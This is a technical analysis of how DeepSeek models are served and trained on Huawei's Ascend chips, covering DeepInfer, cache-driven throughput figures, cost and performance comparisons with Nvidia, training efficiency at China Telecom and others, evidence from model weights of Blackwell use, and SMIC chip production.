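In June 2025, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* described how Huawei served DeepSeek's R1 on its 384-chip machine, which uses the older Ascend 910C. The system has separate pools for prefill, decode and cached results, so an operator can enlarge one without the others. Its decode pool had 160 chips with two dies each, and each die held one expert. The 320 dies had room for the 256 experts in each layer of R1, plus 64 copies of the busiest experts and of the shared expert that every token passes through. Any chip could fetch cached results from any server's memory at about the same speed, so the scheduler could send a returning user to any free chip.

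Huawei's engineers measured 1,943 tokens a second per chip in decode, with each user waiting just under 50 milliseconds for each token. When they cut the wait to 15 milliseconds, throughput fell to 538 tokens a second because each chip could serve far fewer users at once. Prefill reached 6,688 tokens a second per chip, on the generous assumption that all experts received equal work. DeepSeek had reported about 1,850 tokens a second in decode per Nvidia H800, at a similar speed per user. The 910C was therefore roughly level with the chip DeepSeek was using at the time, although Huawei's numbers came from tests and DeepSeek's from a live service.

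Huawei also had code ready soon after DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp that September, as did its rivals Cambricon and Hygon, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei and DeepSeek worked together before the release of V4 in April 2026. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that Huawei supported the model across its whole supernode line on the day it was released. However, DeepSeek warned that throughput would be limited until Huawei shipped 950PR supernodes at scale in the second half of the year.

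Shan and colleagues write that Huawei's chips served part of DeepSeek's official API from the day V4 came out, though they don't say how much. They count Huawei's software as one of only two stacks that worked properly with V4 that day. When V3 and R1 came out, Nvidia's had been the only one.

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. According to VentureBeat (Franzen, 2026), it has 552 billion parameters, almost twice as many as V4 Flash. On 20 October DeepSeek open-sourced DeepInfer, the program that serves this model on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. It also published deepseek-recipe, which converts between text and tokens the same way DeepSeek's own API does (凤凰网科技, 2026). The release of 1 December added the optimizations that DeepSeek uses in production on Ascend.

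Neither release contains all the code needed to serve a model to users. According to *DeepInfer* (박, 2026), the October code only runs batches of prompts offline. It lacks a server to receive users' requests, the KV cache system, the components that coordinate separate prefill and decode machines, and the load balancer between copies of the model. DeepSeek said that the cache and load-balancing code depended too heavily on its internal infrastructure to publish yet. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the December release lacks the same parts. A team that wants to offer V4.1 Flash to customers has to build these parts itself or use vLLM or SGLang, and 박 considers using vLLM or SGLang the realistic choice for now.

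### How V4's design suits the hardware

Shan and colleagues say that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference on Ascend. It's hard to tell which features DeepSeek would have left out if it had used only Nvidia's chips, because the ones that suit Ascend are useful on any accelerator.

The best candidate is V4's small KV cache. The model's layers alternate between two kinds of attention. One merges every four tokens into a single cache entry and reads only the most relevant entries. The other merges every 128 tokens and reads all the entries. A text of 98,000 tokens therefore takes up about 24,500 entries in a layer of the first kind and under 800 in a layer of the second. V4 also keeps a short window of recent tokens uncompressed, since the next word often depends on their exact wording. According to NVIDIA, the cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's.

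A smaller cache eases the 950DT's limits in memory capacity and speed. If a chip has 60 GB free after loading its share of the model, it can hold 60 caches of 1 GB or 600 caches of 100 MB. With smaller caches, it also reads less data for each token it produces. The Ascend 950 also natively supports FP4, the format V4 uses for its experts.

V4 also came with a kernel that overlaps much of the communication between experts with computation. Usually, the chips wait for all the tokens to reach their experts before they start computing. DeepSeek's kernel splits the experts into groups, so a chip can compute for one group while tokens for the next are still arriving. According to Shan and colleagues, DeepSeek puts the theoretical speedup at 1.92 times for V4 Flash. Overlap alone could save that much only if communication otherwise took up nearly half the time. The kernel should be valuable on a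 large Ascend machine, where tokens may have to cross several cabinets, but DeepSeek's Nvidia systems have the same problem on a smaller scale.

The evidence of what Huawei did for V4 is clearer. Shan and colleagues analysed a trace (a record of which operations a chip runs and when) of V4 Flash decoding on 950DTs, with the model spread over 16 ranks, presumably one chip each. The chips ran several streams of operations in parallel. The shared expert added no time because it finished while the other experts were still running, and the same was true of some steps that compress the cache.

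The trace also shows the Ascend 950's ARM cores dividing attention work among the Cube cores. This has to happen before each decode step because V4's sparse attention reads a different selection of entries for each user, which makes the work uneven. On Nvidia's chips, a popular library does similar planning on the server's main processor. Huawei moved it to the chip's ARM cores, which do it once per step while the other cores compute. The planning took only a tiny fraction of the step.

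This evidence makes it believable that V4 ran well on Ascend from the start. But the trace came from Huawei, and it shows how the work was organized without measuring how many users a chip could serve. Shan and colleagues planned to measure that in a separate comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200, using the same test software.

### One request through DeepInfer

Suppose a coding agent sends DeepSeek 98,440 tokens, the average length in the December figures. Most are files and earlier messages that the agent has already sent. The last 2,756 are new, perhaps the output of a test it has just run.

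**Cache lookup.** The system looks for stored results that match the beginning of the text. It can reuse them only up to the first difference, because the results for each token depend on everything before it. DeepSeek stores the compressed entries in its own distributed file system, 3FS, with about 100 pebibytes set aside for them. According to DeepSeek's deployment notes, it keeps these entries for three days for agents and seven for chatbots. An agent that stops overnight can therefore resume the next morning without the system reprocessing the whole text.

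The uncompressed window of recent tokens stays in the servers' memory for only about 180 seconds, which is usually long enough, since more than 98% of lookups succeed. If the window has gone, restoring it exactly would take a lot of computation. Its contents in each layer depend on a window of 128 tokens in the layer below, which reaches further back, so with 40 layers the chip might have to go back about 5,000 tokens. DeepInfer recomputes only the last 128 and ignores anything earlier during that computation, so the result is approximate. 凤凰网 reports that V4.1 uses the same method to prepare the part of the model that generates the answer, and that this and the model's architecture together nearly halve the arithmetic in prefill. The reduction probably comes from running most of the prompt through only part of the model.

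**Prefill.** The chips then process the 2,756 new tokens. DeepSeek's notes describe ordinary eight-chip machines for this stage, with each layer's experts divided among two to eight chips. Prefill supplies thousands of tokens at once, so each expert gets plenty of tokens to process even in a small group of chips, and the data moves only a short distance. The notes cover DeepSeek's service in general, so its Ascend systems may be arranged differently.

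**Transfer.** Decode takes place on a different group of chips, which need the results for both the new tokens and the 95,684 reused ones before they can produce an answer. Because the groups are separate, a long prompt from one user doesn't interrupt the answers that others are receiving, and DeepSeek can change the balance between the groups as traffic changes. V4's small cache also reduces the amount of data to transfer.

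During decoding, DeepSeek divides the experts among 64 to 128 chips. The chips exchange results at the end of every layer, so they all have to wait for the slowest one. If one expert is especially heavily used, its chip delays the whole group. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？* describes how DeepInfer spreads such loads more evenly.

**Scheduling.** Between decode steps, the server's main processor has to record the new tokens, remove finished requests and add waiting ones. If that took 3 milliseconds and each step took 15, the chips would be idle a sixth of the time. DeepInfer therefore prepares the next step while the chips are working on the current one.

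The processor has to plan before the result is available. A request may have 1,000 tokens in its cache and be about to add one, two or three more. DeepInfer reserves room for three, and the chip corrects the length once the number to keep has been determined. The processor also can't free a finished request's memory immediately, because the chip may still be reading it. These details matter as much for correctness as for speed, because if the length is off by one, the model attends to the wrong tokens without any error message.

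A machine that does both prefill and decode needs another rule, because its chips constantly exchange tokens and would get stuck if some switched to prefill while others didn't. DeepInfer takes a vote among the chips' schedulers, then checks that at least one chip has room for a new prompt. Chips with nothing to prefill run an empty step to stay in sync with the rest.

**Speculative decoding.** A component called DSpark drafts several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them in one pass. The model keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one it rejects. With few users, checking five tokens takes little longer than producing one because the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle. With many users, less of that capacity is idle, so checking bad drafts slows other users' answers. DSpark therefore estimates how likely each drafted token is to be right and submits fewer when the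 chances are low. This gave DeepSeek 6% more throughput than always checking five.

Drafting also makes speeds harder to compare. A step of 20 milliseconds gives a user 100 tokens a second if the model keeps two tokens per step, and 75 if it keeps 1.5. The model usually keeps more tokens when the text is predictable, such as code, than when it is unusual prose. Shan and colleagues praise Huawei for publishing the time per step, because customers can divide the number of tokens kept per step in their own work by that time to get their speed. DeepSeek's live speeds already include the effect of drafting on its mix of requests.

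### The figures of 1 December

DeepSeek took its figures from two hours of live traffic to V4.1 Flash on a 128-chip system of 950DTs. 赵 reports that the system ran at 80% load.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average input | 98,440 tokens |
| Median time to first token | 277 ms |
| Time to first token, 90th percentile | 459 ms |
| Output speed per stream | 137.9 tokens a second |
| Share of input found in the cache | 97.2% |
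| Prefill per card at full load, new tokens only | 26,030 tokens a second |
| Prefill per card at full load, including cached tokens | 929,600 tokens a second |
| Revenue per card per hour, at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan |

For a user this is a good service. Half of the requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds and nine in ten within 459, although the average input was as long as a novel. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take another 7 seconds or so. (凤凰网's headline presents 138 tokens a second as the output of one card. It is the speed of one stream, and a card contributes to many streams at once.)

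It is also the best public evidence that Ascend chips can serve a leading model to paying customers. DeepSeek says in its announcement that the system handles large-scale user traffic, but doesn't say how many such systems there are or what share of the traffic they take. Two hours is also too short a period to show how often a 128-chip system fails or how busy it is overnight. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) points out that all the figures are DeepSeek's own. Most of the input also benefited from caching.

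### What a 97.2% hit rate does

Caching accounts for almost all of the most impressive number in the table, about 929,600 input tokens a second per card. A card computes 26,030 new input tokens a second. These are only 2.8% of the input, so the total is 26,030 / 0.028. The other 97.2% are cached and need no prefill arithmetic.

| Hit rate | New tokens in a 98,440-token request | Input tokens a second per card |
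|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98,440 | 26,030 |
| 50% | 49,220 | 52,060 |
| 90% | 9,844 | 260,300 |
| 95% | 4,922 | 520,600 |
| 97.2% | 2,756 | 929,600 |
| 99% | 984 | 2,603,000 |

The calculation assumes that a card always computes new tokens at the same speed. The speed actually varies somewhat with the length of the preceding text, but the pattern would be much the same. When the hit rate is high, small changes in it have a large effect on the total. A fall from 97.2% to 95% would cut the total by 44%. A company whose customers ask short, unrelated questions would have a low hit rate, near the top of the table, even with the same chips and code.

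The hit rate depends on the customers and on the cache system, which DeepSeek hasn't published. Agents produce high hit rates because they resend nearly the same text at every step. For a buyer estimating what an Ascend system could do, 26,030 is a much better starting point than 929,600.

The larger figure also overstates Huawei's progress. It is 139 times the 6,688 tokens a second that Huawei measured for R1 on the 910C in 2025. Without the cache, the ratio is 3.9, and even that reflects the combined effects of a newer chip, a different model and better software.

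In October, DeepSeek published a figure of 155 trillion tokens a day for one cluster, which also needs to be adjusted for cache hits. If the hit rate was similar then and nearly all the tokens were input, the cluster computed only about 4 trillion uncached tokens a day.

### Revenue per card

Caching multiplies the tokens served by 36 but raises revenue much less, because DeepSeek charges very little for cached tokens. Franzen gives off-peak prices for September of $0.15 per million new input tokens, $0.003 per million cached ones and $0.60 per million output tokens. If those prices still applied in December, a card doing only prefill at full load would earn about $14 an hour from new tokens and nearly $10 from cached ones, or 1.7 times the input revenue it would earn from new tokens alone.

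The customer gets most of the benefit. The cache cuts the price of an average request's input by 95%, from about 1.5 cents to 0.07 cents. This probably matters a lot for agents, which may make hundreds of such requests to finish one task.

The 117.9 yuan is about $17 an hour, averaged over the cards in the system. At that rate, a card would generate revenue equal to Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 in about seven weeks. That revenue also has to cover servers, networking, storage, buildings, staff and training the next model. Electricity would use up little of it. Even if each card accounted for 2 kilowatts and power cost 1 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the bill would be 2 yuan per card per hour.

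Quiet hours would lower the average, since an idle card earns nothing, but the same traffic would earn twice as much at peak times, when prices double. Without data on a full day's traffic, it's impossible to say which effect is larger.

### Against Nvidia on the same model

DeepSeek published the Ascend figures alongside those of an unnamed "competitor". 赵 infers that this is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, which is very likely right because DeepInfer supports only that generation of Nvidia chips and the Ascend 950. Both sets of figures are for V4.1 Flash, so this is the fairest public comparison, though it isn't clear whether the two systems had the same traffic or number of chips.

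中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) gives the throughput ratios, and Faisal gives the competitor's median time to first token.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Competitor | Ascend as a share of competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% slower |
| Output speed per stream, few users | 332 tokens/s | about 353 tokens/s | 94% |
| Prefill throughput per card | 26,030 tokens/s | about 79,000 tokens/s | 33% |
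| Decode throughput per card | – | – | 42% |
| Revenue per card per hour | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |

(The competitor's stream speed and prefill throughput follow from the ratios.)

A single user would hardly notice the difference between the systems, but an operator with many users would need two to three Ascend cards to replace one of the competitor's. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* puts the gap at 7% with 8 users and 64% with 256.

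A B200 reads its memory twice as fast as a 950DT, but the two nearly tie with few users, probably because neither chip has much to read. V4.1 Flash takes up roughly 280 GB if most of its parameters are in FP4. Spread over 128 chips, that is about 2.2 GB each, which a 950DT can read in just over half a millisecond. At 332 tokens a second, each token takes 3 milliseconds. Most of that time probably goes to starting kernels and passing tokens between chips at each layer, and a faster chip doesn't shorten those delays much. With hundreds of users, the chips have more arithmetic to do, and Nvidia's advantage shows.

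钛媒体 puts the Ascend chip's arithmetic speed at 17.9% of the competitor's and its measured performance at 36.9%, and credits software with the difference. Software helped, but memory speed also explains part of it. If the competitor is a B200, the 950DT has about 18% of its arithmetic speed and 50% of its memory speed, so a workload that needs both should fall somewhere in between. Prefill, which depends more on arithmetic, reaches 33% of the competitor's performance, while decode reaches 42%.

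In October DeepSeek said its cluster earned $38 per GPU-hour at off-peak prices. That is closer to the competitor's revenue of 318.1 yuan (about $46) than to the Ascend's 117.9 yuan (about $17), so the October cluster probably consisted mostly of Nvidia chips. If so, DeepSeek was still using Nvidia hardware for a large part of its serving a few weeks before the Ascend announcement.

Most other published Nvidia results are for different models or conditions. For example, Shan and colleagues' best result, $0.156 per million output tokens on GB300 systems, is an estimated cost for V4 Pro with 8,000-token inputs. It can't be compared with DeepSeek's revenue from a smaller model with inputs 12 times as long.

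For a buyer free to choose either chip, these revenue figures mean the Ascend card would have to cost no more than 37% of the competitor's price to earn as much per yuan spent on chips. Epoch AI assumes a B300 costs $40,000, and 37% of that is about $14,800, well below the $20,000 it assumes for a 950DT. The B200 is older and may well cost less than the B300, in which case the Ascend card would have to be cheaper still. But most Chinese companies can't legally buy either Nvidia chip, and at 118 yuan of revenue an hour, the Ascend card could still be a very good investment for them.

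## Training models on Ascend chips

Chips that serve a model well may still be poor for training one. If a serving machine fails, its operator can send the affected requests to another. A training run is a single long calculation that may occupy thousands of chips for months, and at every step the chips have to wait for the slowest one. Several Chinese companies have trained large models on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek tried in 2025 and reportedly failed. The available evidence suggests it pre-trained V4 on Nvidia's chips.

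### Thousands of chips in step

When several groups of chips train copies of the same model, they combine their gradients at the end of each step. A gradient measures how a small change to one parameter would affect the prediction error. A model with 285 billion parameters has one gradient for each, which adds up to 570 GB at two bytes per gradient, and the chips have to exchange all of them at every step.

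Small delays matter more when a training run uses more chips. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a paper from China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, reports that the lab's engineers stopped background programs from interrupting the ordinary processors that feed work to the Ascend chips. This made training 1% to 2% faster on 512 chips and 5% to 10% faster on 8,192. The interruptions presumably lasted no longer on the larger cluster, but there were 16 times as many places where one could delay the whole run.

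A failure can stop the whole run. The operators then have to replace the broken part, reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the lost work. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1, a run on 8,192 chips would stop about four times a day, and if each recovery took three hours, half the day would be lost. China Telecom's team said it had cut recovery from three hours to minutes and kept its cluster available more than 96% of the time, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). These claims are consistent, since 96% availability with four failures a day leaves about 14 minutes for each recovery.

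Rounding errors are harder to notice than failures. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a chip could add 1 a thousand times without changing the total. Sums of many small gradients can go wrong the same way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's paper on the model, describes two precautions. When chips exchange the experts' gradients in BF16, the software rounds each one up or down at random, with the odds set so that the average result equals the original value. The receiving chip then adds the rounded gradients in a 32-bit format.

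The order of the additions also affects the result, because the chip rounds after each one. DeepSeek fixes the order so that repeating a run gives identical bits, which makes it much easier to trace a sudden jump in the error to its cause. A lab that moves to a new chip has to redo much of this work, since the new kernels may add and round differently.

China Telecom's trillion-parameter model predicted text better than the 285-billion-parameter version but did worse on tests. QbitAI (量子位) reports that the cause was a mismatch between the training and inference software, whose results differed in the second decimal place. The smaller model had worked despite this mismatch. The engineers had to go through the larger model's layers one by one until the differences were below 8 × 10⁻⁸.

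### Model FLOPs utilization

Engineers often judge a training run by its model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into calculations the model strictly needs. A token takes about six operations per active parameter: two to make the prediction and four to calculate the gradients. This gives the formula

MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) / (chips × peak operations per second per chip)

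Suppose 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, train a model with 20 billion active parameters. Each token takes 120 billion operations, so the chips could process 8.3 million tokens a second at peak speed. If they process 2.5 million, the MFU is 30%, and training on 10 trillion tokens takes 46 days. At an MFU of 12%, it would take 116 days.

No lab gets close to 100% utilization from its chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026) assumes 35% when it estimates how many chips a lab used. For DeepSeek's V3, this gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips. DeepSeek has disclosed 2,048, so 35% seems about right for a competent lab on Nvidia hardware.

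The simple formula leaves out attention, which can dominate the arithmetic when the texts are very long.

### The failed attempt with R2

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips. Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips after R1's success that January. The newspaper's three unnamed sources described "persistent technical issues" during training, as quoted in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). The team couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

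The timing was awkward for Beijing because the government had warned Chinese AI firms against buying Nvidia's H20 only days earlier (Semafor, *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure*, 2025).

In June, TechNode (2025) had relayed a different account of the delay, in which The Information blamed a shortage of H20s and said that Liang was dissatisfied with R2's performance. Both accounts could be right, because a lab short of Nvidia chips has more reason to try Ascend, and a troubled training run can produce a disappointing model. But both rest on unnamed sources, so it's hard to say how much of the delay was due to Huawei's chips.

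Number formats may have been part of the difficulty. DeepSeek had trained V3 largely in FP8, which the Ascend chips of the time didn't support natively. When DeepSeek released V3.1 that August, it said the model's new number format was meant for "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips" (Fortune, 2025). The Ascend 950 has since added FP8 support.

### Post-training V4-Pro on the 910C

Ten months later, on 5 June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a different team had post-trained V4-Pro, DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Post-training covers only the later stages of training. According to Feng, Huawei worked with Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. Feng doesn't list DeepSeek among the participants.

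The announcement called this "full-parameter" post-training, which means the team adjusted every parameter in the model. A less demanding and very common method freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. Full-parameter training needs far more memory because the usual software keeps three extra 4-byte numbers for each parameter: a precise copy of the parameter and two running averages based on its gradients. For V4-Pro, these take up 19.2 TB, enough to fill the memory of 150 Ascend 910Cs, not counting the model itself.

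*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper by the Loop Area Institute's training team, reports an MFU of only 11.67% with the open-source recipe the team started from. Communication took up 52% of the time the chips spent running kernels. Nearly half of this communication time went to combining partial results and gradients, and more than a third to passing data between groups of chips that held different layers. Traffic between experts took up only 14.5%, which the paper attributes to the supernode's fast links.

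The computation was inefficient too. One profiled training step launched 206,503 kernels, and 58% of them finished in under 20 microseconds. The slowest kernel, which calculates gradients for V4's sparse attention, took 17% of the computing time. It spent most of that time moving data, and the chip's arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of it.

The team made several changes:

- They split the attention layers' matrices among two chips instead of four, so the chips had fewer partial results to combine.
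- They moved the extra numbers for each parameter to the servers' main memory and fetched the next batch while the chips were updating the current one.
- They merged chains of small kernels, and used an AI agent called AuraKernel to rewrite the slowest large ones.

They also rejected a schedule based on DualPipe, which DeepSeek used on Nvidia chips to overlap expert traffic with computation. On their Ascend system, it would have needed too much memory, and expert traffic already added little overhead.

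Together, the changes raised the MFU to 34.22%, so the same work took about a third of the time. DeepSeek seems to have achieved a similar MFU when it trained V3 on Nvidia's H800. The 910C has a lower peak computing speed, but the result suggests that a skilled team can use it about as fully as an Nvidia chip, at least for this kind of job.

The team wanted to make V4-Pro better at operations research, which covers problems such as scheduling deliveries and allocating resources. They continued pre-training the model on texts from the field, then fine-tuned it on worked examples. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. The smaller V4-Flash improved from about 60.5% to 71.8%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini.

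This result was useful, but much easier to achieve than building V4. The fine-tuning set had about 10,000 examples. Even if each were 10,000 tokens long, the total would be 100 million tokens, while pre-training a large model takes trillions. The team also started from a working model and didn't use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Modern labs rely heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning and agents.

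### Models pre-trained on Chinese chips

In mid-June, Shen wrote that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. Some smaller or less prominent models already had been, and the evidence has improved since.

| Model and developer | Parameters | Chips | Stage on Chinese chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image, Zhipu | about 16 billion | Ascend | Image training | Announcement |
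| Pangu Ultra, Huawei | 135 billion | 8,192 Ascend | Pre-training | Paper |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei | 718 billion | about 6,000 Ascend | Pre-training | Paper |
| LongCat-2.0, Meituan | – | "AI ASIC superpods" | All training | Company statement; no Nvidia trace in the weights |
| Xing 4, China Telecom | 285 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Pre-training | Paper |

GLM-Image, an image generator, is the weakest evidence in the table. Zhipu said it trained the model on Ascend servers, but the larger part of the model started as one of Zhipu's existing text models. Unemployment Labs finds that the newest of Zhipu's GLM text models it could examine started on Nvidia's Hopper chips. Another example is BitCPM-CANN, named after Huawei's CANN software and made by the Chinese company ModelBest. ModelBest is known for small models that run on phones, which are much less demanding to train.

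Huawei's own Pangu models are better evidence. In 2025 papers, Huawei reported an MFU above 50% for Pangu Ultra and 30% for Pangu Ultra MoE. The gap makes sense because Pangu Ultra is a dense model. Every token uses all the parameters, so the chips can do large, regular multiplications without sending tokens to experts on other chips. But Huawei designed both the models and the chips, so it is hard to infer from the papers how an outside lab would fare. In September 2026 Huawei released the pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning code for openPangu-2.0, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). Labs with enough Ascend chips can now test the method themselves.

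Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods". The phrase fits Huawei's supernodes but doesn't name the chipmaker. Unemployment Labs found no sign of Nvidia hardware in the published weights, which supports Meituan's claim.

### Xing 4

China Telecom's Xing 4 is the best-documented case of a company other than Huawei pre-training a large model on Ascend. The 285-billion-parameter version is a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion parameters per token. China Telecom has published the weights of this version as Xing4.1-Preview. It has also published a 29-billion-parameter model that it trained entirely on Ascend.

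The lab designed the model to fit the chip. The 910C is strong at matrix multiplication but weaker at vector work and memory speed, so fewer, larger layers suit it better. A 45-layer design with wider experts trained about 10% faster than a 60-layer design with a similar number of parameters.

They also changed how the chips share the work. A common method, pipeline parallelism, gives each group of chips a different set of layers and passes batches from one group to the next. With four groups and eight batches, a simple pipeline needs 11 time slots, because the last group waits three slots for its first batch. Each group works for eight slots and is idle for three, or 27% of the time.

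China Telecom removed pipeline parallelism. Each chip in a supernode stores a slice of the parameters and gathers the rest of a layer from the other chips just before it needs them. Only the combined gradients travel between supernodes, where the links are slower. While the chips calculate the gradients for one layer, they send out those of the previous layer and fetch the parameters for the next.

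The lab tested this and other changes on 1,024 chips, with texts of 262,144 tokens.

| Configuration | Time per step |
|---|---|
| Simple pipeline | 36.4 s |
| Interleaved pipeline | 34.2 s |
| No pipeline | 31.8 s |
| No pipeline, and one chip computes each matrix update | 28.9 s |
| The same, and keeps selected results instead of recomputing them | 26.9 s |
| The same as the 28.9 s version, but calculates some attention gradients earlier | 24.5 s |

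Removing the pipeline cut the step time by 13%, less than half of the theoretical 27%, probably because the chips now spend more time fetching parameters. The change to matrix updates saved another 9%. Xing 4 uses an update rule called Muon, which needs a whole matrix at once, but each chip stores only a slice. In the earlier version, every chip in a group assembled the full matrix and did the same calculation. Now one chip does the calculation and sends the others their slices.

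It is hard to calculate an MFU from these times. The simple formula gives about 17 TFLOPS per chip for the fastest configuration, which is less than 5% of the peak even if the paper counts each of the 910C's two dies as a chip. But the formula leaves out attention and the search for relevant earlier tokens, which together took up nearly two thirds of the profiled computing time at this text length. Most pre-training uses much shorter texts, so the MFU for the full run was probably a lot higher.

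量子位 reports a much higher figure from the team's livestream. On the 910C, training at first reached 60% of the performance expected from Nvidia hardware with the same rated computing power, and tuning raised "training efficiency" to 93%. An MFU of 93% would be far beyond any known run of this kind, so the figure appears to be a comparison with Nvidia. It is hard to interpret without details of the Nvidia baseline.

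The finished model seems to be good. In the November rankings from SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark series, Xing4.1-Preview tied for third in agent tasks. It also came third in coding, ten points ahead of a July version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which is about the same size. One set of rankings isn't conclusive, but it suggests that Ascend chips can be used to train competitive models.

China Telecom is now training a trillion-parameter version, and during the livestream it showed the dashboard of a cluster of about 10,000 domestic chips. The team said that most research on training had been done with CUDA, so it had to reproduce every step itself when it moved to Chinese software. Huawei counts more than 40 models trained natively on Ascend, including both large and small ones.

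### What DeepSeek trains on

The best evidence of which chips DeepSeek used for V4 comes from the model's published weights. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers, whose pattern depends on a starting value, or seed, and how the GPU divides the work among its cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the original pattern. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and ways of dividing the work for matches to these traces.

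V4-Flash's pattern matched Nvidia's B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and V4-Pro's matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. All four chips belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which companies can't export to China without an American licence. The matches were far too strong to be chance. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the researchers reproduced the V4-Flash pattern on a physical Blackwell chip.

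This identifies only the chip on which DeepSeek created the starting values. A lab could do that on one machine and train on another, but would have little reason to. The weights also don't show where the chips were, so DeepSeek might have rented them abroad. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a wide range of 750 to 6,000 chips.

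DeepSeek's own paper also suggests this. It says V4's training kernels collect attention gradients in a separate buffer for each "SM", Nvidia's name for a GPU core. It mentions Ascend as one of two platforms on which DeepSeek tested a method for overlapping communication with computation. The speedups it reports, 1.5 to 1.96 times, are for inference. Inference includes generating answers for reinforcement learning, a part of post-training that Ascend chips could do while Nvidia's chips calculate the gradients.

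There is less evidence about V4.1 Flash. It isn't among the six Chinese models that Unemployment Labs links to Blackwell. However, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily said in November that Ascend chips had mainly supported inference for DeepSeek's models. V4.1 was therefore also more likely trained on Nvidia chips.

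### V5 and Huawei's forecast for 2027

Liang told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority for DeepSeek and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. STAR Market Daily, citing several industry sources, reported that DeepSeek would train V5 on Ascend. Li described the same plan a day later and gave 2027 as the date, so the two reports may well have a common origin.

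At FP8, a Blackwell chip is about 4.5 times as fast as an Ascend 950DT. Matching the estimated hardware for V4-Pro at the same 35% MFU would therefore take roughly 9,000 to 11,000 DTs, or about 9 to 11 of Huawei's 1,024-chip supernodes. At 25% MFU, it would take 13,000 to 16,000 chips. V5 will probably need more computing power than V4, and Epoch AI says that frontier models take tens of thousands of chips to train. China Telecom's 8,192-chip run is a good start, but training V5 would be harder and would use newer, less familiar hardware.

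The network should be fast enough if DeepSeek places the experts carefully. According to DeepSeek's paper, each 1 GB/s of bandwidth is enough to hide V4-Pro's expert traffic behind 6.1 TFLOPS of computation. The estimated 170 GB/s per chip between racks in one supernode would therefore support about 1,040 TFLOPS, almost exactly the DT's peak at FP8. The estimated 55 GB/s between 1,024-chip groups would support only a third of the peak. DeepSeek would do best to keep each set of experts within one supernode and send only gradients between supernodes, much as China Telecom does.

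Huawei forecast in September that Ascend chips would be widely used for training in 2027, according to *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools*. The forecast is vague, and Huawei has an incentive to be optimistic. But it is plausible for post-training and for training mid-sized models, since outside teams have already done both on the older 910C. Chinese labs also need the capacity. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave his company's new M4 model only 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the main constraint in building it, according to Chi and Xu. A lab in that position may accept slower chips and months of debugging if the alternative is to train a smaller model.

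## Huawei's chip production and roadmap

In September 2026 Xu admitted that Huawei couldn't make enough Ascend chips even for customers in China, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. Huawei had also raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, telling customers that components were in short supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The scarcest component is probably HBM.

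### Compute dies at SMIC

Ascend chips are made on silicon wafers 300 mm across. Lithography machines project the pattern of each circuit layer onto the wafer with light, and other machines then etch the pattern or fill it with metal. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China.

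SMIC uses older lithography machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A single exposure can print lines roughly 80 nanometres apart, which is too coarse for a modern processor. SMIC therefore prints the finest layers in several passes, each adding lines between the earlier ones, a technique called multipatterning. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds to the risk that a speck of dust or a slight misalignment will ruin a die.

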